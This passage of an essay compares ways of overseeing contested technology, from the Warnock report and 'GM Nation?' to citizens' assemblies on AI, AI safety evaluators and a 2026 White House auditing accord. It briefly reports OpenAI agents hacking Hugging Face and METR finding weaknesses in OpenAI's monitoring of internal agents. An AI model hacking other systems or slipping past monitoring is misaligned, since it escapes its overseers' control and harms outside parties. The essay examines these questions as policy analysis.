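The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body, credits the Act's long life to the ethical foundations in Warnock's report. The 14-day limit alone can't explain it, because an American government board had proposed the same limit in 1979, and *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* notes that only the British report led to a law. Warnock thought the limit and the licensing authority were the committee's two most essential achievements, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock*. The authority could inspect laboratories and withdraw licences, so the public didn't have to rely on scientists to enforce the limit themselves.

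Parliament's role probably mattered too. Opponents of embryo research lost a free vote, in which members didn't have to follow their parties, after six years of public argument. A defeat like that is easier to accept than a decision by a committee of 16 people.

But the rule was also easy for scientists to obey. It took them more than 30 years to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for even 13 days, so the limit prevented almost nothing for most of that time. Pressure to change it grew once they could reach it. In 2024 the HFEA itself recommended doubling the limit, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

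There is a reasonable scientific case for extending the 14-day limit, and Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* cites a report suggesting that the public would support it. But people who accepted 14 days as a firm line may conclude that it moves whenever scientists want to cross it. Warnock, who died in 2019, thought it was too soon to extend the limit because the public needed more time to understand what researchers were doing.

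### "GM Nation?"

Before deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially, the British government paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?", which an independent board ran for about six weeks in the summer of 2003. One official aim, quoted in *Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004), was to inform the government about "the nature and spectrum of the public's views".

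Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form. The Open University reports about 37,000 feedback forms and almost 3 million website hits. According to Just Food, 86 percent of participants said they didn't want to eat GM food and 2 percent said they would be happy to.

The organisers knew that people with strong opinions would be most eager to take part, so they also recruited ten small groups of people who didn't already know much about GM crops and hadn't been involved in the controversy. Each group met once at the beginning and once at the end. According to the debate's official report, these people were less certain at first but became more worried about the risks as they learned more.

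Academic evaluators commissioned a separate opinion survey as soon as the debate ended, and only 36 percent of people in it opposed GM food, as FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) describes. Some of the gap comes from the questions, since a person can dislike the idea of eating GM food without opposing it. Suppose, though, that the two questions measured the same thing. If opponents were *k* times as likely as everyone else to take part, then

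0.36*k* ÷ (0.36*k* + 0.64) = 0.86

and *k* is about 11. Opponents would have had to be 11 times as keen to participate, which is possible when taking part means giving up an evening to discuss maize.

Poor timing also weakened the debate. A House of Commons committee called it "an opportunity missed" in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (TSO, 2003). The government's economic review, its science review and the results of its farm trials all came out too late to inform the discussion. The committee blamed the government for providing too little money and setting "an absurdly tight deadline". One of the debate's evaluators said such exercises need careful design and shouldn't be rushed.

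The findings had no clear influence on policy. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, promised to reflect on them. In March 2004 she rejected a general ban and gave conditional approval to one variety of GM maize, which had done better than other GM crops in the farm trials. Its maker, Bayer, abandoned it within weeks because of the conditions. Opponents got what they wanted that year, but more because of the farm trials and Bayer's finances than because of the 37,000 forms.

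### Citizens deliberate about AI

Organisers of public deliberation now usually avoid the open door of "GM Nation?" by choosing participants at random. This doesn't completely solve the problem, because people can decline. For a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, the research university EPFL and the University of Geneva wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Only 177 of them, or 2.5 percent, were willing and able to attend for four days. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows how the volunteers differed from all 734 people who answered the questionnaire:

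| | Answered the questionnaire | Volunteered | Took part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Politically on the right (8–10 on a 0–10 scale) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The organisers corrected for education and, in part, for politics by weighting the final draw. They had collected people's opinions of AI in the questionnaire but didn't use them in the selection.

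The assembly's 40 members made 20 non-binding proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. On average they reported a more favourable view of AI afterwards, and they rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. But the assembly met at EPFL's AI center, Marcel Salathé of that center gave the introductory lecture, and one of the proposals was lasting funding for AI research at places such as EPFL. The members may well have thought of the funding proposal themselves, though a suspicious outsider would still have preferred another host. There was also no control group to show whether the lectures changed people's minds.

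Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they discuss balanced briefing material and question experts. For *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado in October 2025 to discuss Colorado's AI law. It also surveyed 340 people who didn't take part, to separate the effect of deliberation from that of the news.

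A month later the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. Its *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were cautious about using agents for medical and financial tasks, but became more open to it if users had safeguards such as final approval. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, were partners in the project. Outside academics and nonprofits checked the briefing material for balance, which is a real protection. But the forum still looks more like thoughtful market research than public control. The lab had told companies that it would improve "product market fit" and help build "trust and legitimacy with users", and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarises the findings without naming a product decision that they changed.

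The AI assembly closest to a real decision took place in Snohomish County, Washington, in May and June 2026. Reporters had revealed that officials in Everett were using ChatGPT for their work, and the county council wanted advice on its own use of AI. *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) describes how 29 randomly selected residents were each paid $500 to meet over three weekends. A recommendation needed 80 percent support, so six members could block it if everyone voted. Of more than 50 proposals, 35 passed. These include telling people when they are dealing with an AI, keeping humans as the final decision-makers and creating an oversight board that includes residents.

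One member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that organisers were "very dismissive" of environmental concerns and kept steering people back to the set question. This is the same objection made to Asilomar, on a smaller scale. The organisers replied that they had to stay on the subject the council wanted advice about. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, which counts 40 members, the assembly put in more than 1,000 hours in total. That is roughly 25 to 35 hours each, about a third of what the Cambridge board spent.

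The council formally recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Recognition alone does not commit the council to act on the recommendations. Councilman Jared Mead expected to adopt some of them but not all, and said he would be disappointed if the council just filed them away.

These groups discussed county offices, jobs, shopping agents and automated decisions about housing. None had to judge whether AI might escape human control, or whether companies should slow down. In the Swiss questionnaire, 63 percent were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, but none of the 20 proposals would limit the most capable models. So we can learn little from recent deliberation on AI about whether ordinary people would believe the warnings after hearing both sides.

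### Could an assembly judge the frontier?

In their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, (2026) argue that companies and countries might all prefer a shared slowdown, but each needs assurance that the others are keeping to it. Evaluators can't give a rival government that assurance if the companies engage them and set the thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of both the companies and national governments, that all sides could trust to provide it.

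The Cambridge board suggests that lay people can master a technical dispute if they have enough time. But its members were able to question scientists who disagreed in public about published research, whereas much of the evidence about frontier models is inside the companies. An assembly would depend on experts with access to explain that evidence, and critics would ask who chose those experts. Members from authoritarian countries might not be free to disagree with their governments, and neither the US nor the Chinese government would have to follow the assembly's recommendations.

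Governments often ignore even local assemblies. Leighninger, an American specialist in public participation, writes in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* (2026) that technically excellent processes often produce thoughtful recommendations that go nowhere, while more modest ones sometimes change policy. Good design, such as random selection and balanced briefings, is therefore not enough. A panel still looks like decoration if its sponsor has already decided, sets a question that leaves out what people are worried about, or can drop the advice without explanation.

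The last problem is the easiest to fix. Snohomish County could publicly answer each of its assembly's 35 recommendations, with reasons, by a set date, as American transport officials must do when crash investigators make recommendations to them. A government convening an assembly on frontier AI could promise to do the same before choosing the members.

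## How do today's AI safety bodies compare?

No AI safety body today can both inspect AI companies without their consent and publish whatever it finds. Government institutes and nonprofit evaluators test unreleased models with the companies' permission. International scientific panels can write what they like but rely mostly on public evidence. None of these bodies can order a company to do anything.

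The table compares six AI safety bodies on the same questions, as of late 2026. The answers about publication are the least certain, because most agreements between companies and their testers are confidential.

| Body | Who pays | Who appoints its leaders | Who chooses what it examines | Access to unreleased models | Can it publish without permission? | Does its advice bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
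| UK AI Security Institute | British government | British government | The institute, among models that companies share | By voluntary agreement | Its own conclusions, but not company secrets | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US government | Commerce Department | The center, among models that companies share | By voluntary agreement | If the government agrees, but not company secrets | No |
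| International AI Safety Report | Mainly the British government | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | The chair and writers | None guaranteed | Yes | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN, with voluntary contributions | UN General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | The panel, within its UN mandate | None guaranteed | Yes | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Member companies | Members decide what to share | No, members control it | No |
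| METR | Donors | Its own board | METR, within limits the company accepts | Negotiated each time | Depends on the agreement | No |

### Government testers

The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science and technology department and has a budget of roughly £66 million a year. AI companies can't cut that budget, though they could stop sharing their models with it. The institute has published findings unflattering to these companies. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

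A more awkward problem is that its parent department also tries to attract AI investment and in 2025 signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Before 2000, British food safety officials were in a similar position because they worked for the ministry that promoted farming.

The American center's official instructions contain the same conflict. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to test AI for national security risks, but also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

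The US government then drew up a framework for vetting frontier models before release, and decided to keep it secret. Only companies that choose to take part will know the details, Forlini (2026) reported in August in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met officials to discuss the framework. Smaller labs were unhappy, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

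Secrecy can be justified, because a developer that knows the exact tests can train a model to pass them. But the largest companies have seen these private rules and their challengers haven't, which fits the capture claim better than California's published law does. The framework is voluntary, so it doesn't legally keep anyone out of the market, but it could still give the companies that have seen it a head start if customers or officials come to expect approval under it.

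### Scientific panels and the companies' own forum

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit and chose Bengio to lead it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Governments and companies can comment on drafts, but the chair and writers decide what goes in. The report makes no policy recommendations.

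These rules protect well against companies choosing the findings. They do less to reassure people who suspect a knowledge bias, because Bengio is one of the most prominent people warning of catastrophe. The report deals with this partly by setting out where experts disagree. *Time* reported that the United States declined to back the second edition after supporting the first.

The UN panel has a broader political mandate. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Members serve as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the report, published in July, left open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. They aren't hostile to the idea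 of a panel, since Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed one. Their complaint is fair, though the panel is very young, and the UN climate panel went more than 20 years without a conflict-of-interest policy.

The Frontier Model Forum is the easiest of the six to suspect. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes technical guidance, helps members share information about threats, and runs a research fund of more than $10 million, to which philanthropists also contributed. Unlike the nuclear plant owners' institute, the Forum does not inspect or grade its members, and no member has to share the bill for another's accident. Its publications are useful evidence of what the companies can agree on, but they reveal little about whether any one of them is safe.

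### What METR can see and publish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, doesn't accept payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though it has accepted free access and computing credits from them. It relies on donations, including about $17 million committed in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme connected with the TED conferences.

So METR has no fees to lose when it criticises a company, but the policy does less to answer the elite network claim. METR began inside the nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate OpenAI for METR this summer, previously spent years at Open Philanthropy. These people know the subject well, but they are also the kind of people the claim is about.

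AI safety bodies' terms of access seem to have improved. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. A year later, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to hack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. It opens by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. OpenAI could therefore still remove material, but METR could tell readers when a removal was important to the conclusions.

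In October METR reported on a longer exercise, in which two researchers spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. METR called it a pilot for giving outsiders deep access to a company's systems, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The researchers published several weaknesses in the monitoring and estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of the relevant agent traffic was eligible for it.

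A company that only wanted good publicity probably wouldn't have agreed to that. But OpenAI had no legal duty to let the researchers in, and it can decline next time. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not evaluated those claims, so readers have only the company's word for the fixes.

### FrontierMath and the late disclosure

Epoch AI, which later reviewed the evidence on Mythos Preview, damaged its reputation in 2024 by hiding a funder. That November it published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for measuring AI, without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2 percent. Epoch AI updated its paper that day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

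In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Six of them told Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, that they hadn't realised OpenAI would get access that other companies lacked. Most weren't sure they would have contributed if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, admitted the mistake. He said the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. It had promised not to train its models on them, but only verbally. Epoch AI said it was keeping back a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see.

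Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise or that its money influenced the questions. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10 percent, a result unfavourable to OpenAI, its funder. The two companies' tests used different versions of the model, different amounts of computing power and partly different problems, so the gap between their scores doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated.

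The secrecy caused the damage. If the first version of the paper had named OpenAI and described its access, readers could have taken both into account when they saw the 25 percent score. They found out only after the score had made headlines, and then had to wonder what else the contract said. Epoch AI now discloses such arrangements, but its work needs more checking than it would have if it had disclosed them from the start.

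### The cryptographers' panel

Outside experts did better in November 2026, when rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption that protects the internet. On 28 November the *Guardian* reported that leading AI companies were holding back important findings about cryptography. The next day 21 cryptographers announced the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). No public evidence had confirmed a practical break. People seem to have suspected the group of working for Anthropic almost immediately, since the headline of Kanchwala's article quotes a denial (*'Not An Anthropic Group': 21 Cryptographers Form Review Group*).

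Anthropic published its papers on Monday. It had shown drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier, so CIRG was able to publish an assessment the same day. The main paper described how a future quantum computer could attack the kind of mathematics behind two new American encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why this was less alarming than it sounds. If the size of each component (*n*) grows while the number of components (*k*) stays the same, the time the attack needs grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the standards fix *n* at 256 and raise *k* to increase security. Against the weakest versions of the two standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable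 universe has about 80. Older attacks need much less computing, but even those are far beyond anyone's reach.

CIRG advised people to keep moving to the new standards, because the old systems would be far easier for a quantum computer to break. It also expected others to improve the attack soon, and couldn't say whether those improvements would make it practical. Otto (2026) summed up the findings in much the same way as his headline, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*.

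The panel's members had interests of their own. They serve in a personal capacity, and CIRG lists their employers, which include IBM and Andreessen's investment firm. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design both standards, so he might prefer to hear that they are safe. These interests matter less than they would elsewhere because the papers are public, and colleagues who had read the same proofs would soon challenge a cryptographer who played down a real break.

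CIRG also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. If companies publish only their successful attacks, outsiders can't tell whether the other systems are strong or the models never tested them.

The panel could calm people only about the findings it had seen. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had separately found other weaknesses, in cryptography that now protects the internet, so the rumours were partly true. The companies had reported these weaknesses to the US government, consulted it about what to disclose, and brought forward the replacement of their own systems to the first half of 2027. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. The secrecy is easy to defend because publishing the details could help attackers, but outsiders must take the companies'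 reassurance on trust.

### The White House accord

Most of the bodies above existed before the autumn. The accord of 29 September would add private auditors hired by the AI companies themselves. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX.

Each company promised internal controls to track what its models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems. Each also promised a team to oversee the controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to review the results. According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They add that the companies already did some of these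 things or had promised to.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when they met the government's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January. They only "will aim" to hold the first board reviews by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is still no deadline for an auditor to finish its work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

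Oddly, these deadlines require each company to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will presumably check. The company writes those standards itself, so an auditor could truthfully report that the company meets them even if they are weak.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is checking. It might also agree to examine so little that a favourable report means almost nothing. Desai would profit from stricter professional standards, since her firm already meets many of them, but she describes the gap accurately.

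American accounting had the same gap until 2002. Arthur Andersen earned about as much from advising Enron as from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of advice to the listed companies they audit, put committees of independent directors in charge of hiring auditors, and created a public board to inspect the auditors' work. The accord includes such a committee but lacks the other protections.

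### Who should choose the auditor?

Several proposals would have government license private auditors. Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and whom Sacks later targeted, proposed an early version with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in 2019. Government would set the safety goals and license private regulators to pursue them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* instead proposes optional certification, which would protect certified companies from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

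Auditors may compete by being lenient. Clark and Hadfield propose that government check the private regulators and withdraw licences from bad ones. That helps only if officials can recognise a bad audit, and if they could do that easily, they would have less need of private auditors. Protection from lawsuits makes the problem worse because it makes a favourable certificate worth a lot of money.

A company that controls its auditors' reports can also hide the unfavourable ones, as a sponsor can with research. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of five competent auditors has a 20 percent chance of missing it. If the company can hire all five quietly and publish only the report it likes best, the chance that it gets at least one clean report is

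1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied more than 400 of these factories. Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Later they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

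Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Smoke is also much easier to measure a second time than the chance that a model will deceive its developer. Still, some of the same auditors worked under both systems, so the dishonesty came largely from the arrangement rather than the auditors.

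AI companies would find it harder to hide things from Amodei's embedded evaluators than from a visiting auditor, but the evaluators might also come to see things as the companies do. This has happened to bank supervisors, even though banks don't choose them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what its supervisors had missed. He found they were too deferential to the banks, and one employee told him of seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job.

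### Access, expertise and cost

Evaluators can reply that a perfectly independent outsider would see nothing. METR could insist on an unlimited right to publish, but a company with secrets to protect might then refuse to let it in. The public learned more from METR's six days inside OpenAI, under a known redaction policy, than it would have from a critical letter written from outside. This is a reasonable defence of voluntary access as a start. It also supports a legal right of access, because evaluators who can't be shut out don't have to worry about being invited back.

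The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Trump told reporters at the signing that it was very hard for someone from outside to get into such complex models. Many of the people who can examine them have worked for an AI company, trained with people who work for one, or hope to work for one later. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave very few evaluators. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while professional auditors understand evidence and internal controls, and that neither skill automatically qualifies someone for the whole job. Mixed teams would help, and accountants are less likely than machine learning researchers to have ties to OpenAI.

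METR's refusal of company money also limits how much it can do. If each of the accord's six companies had 20 embedded evaluators, at a cost of $500,000 a year each, the total would be $60 million a year, more than three times METR's Audacious commitment. Each company's share would be $10 million, less than 0.02 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August. Donors would struggle to pay the total every year, but the companies could easily afford it, so company money will probably have to cover most of the cost. In Gujarat the common fund, rather than the factory being audited, paid the auditor, but the accord leaves each company to hire and pay its own evaluators.
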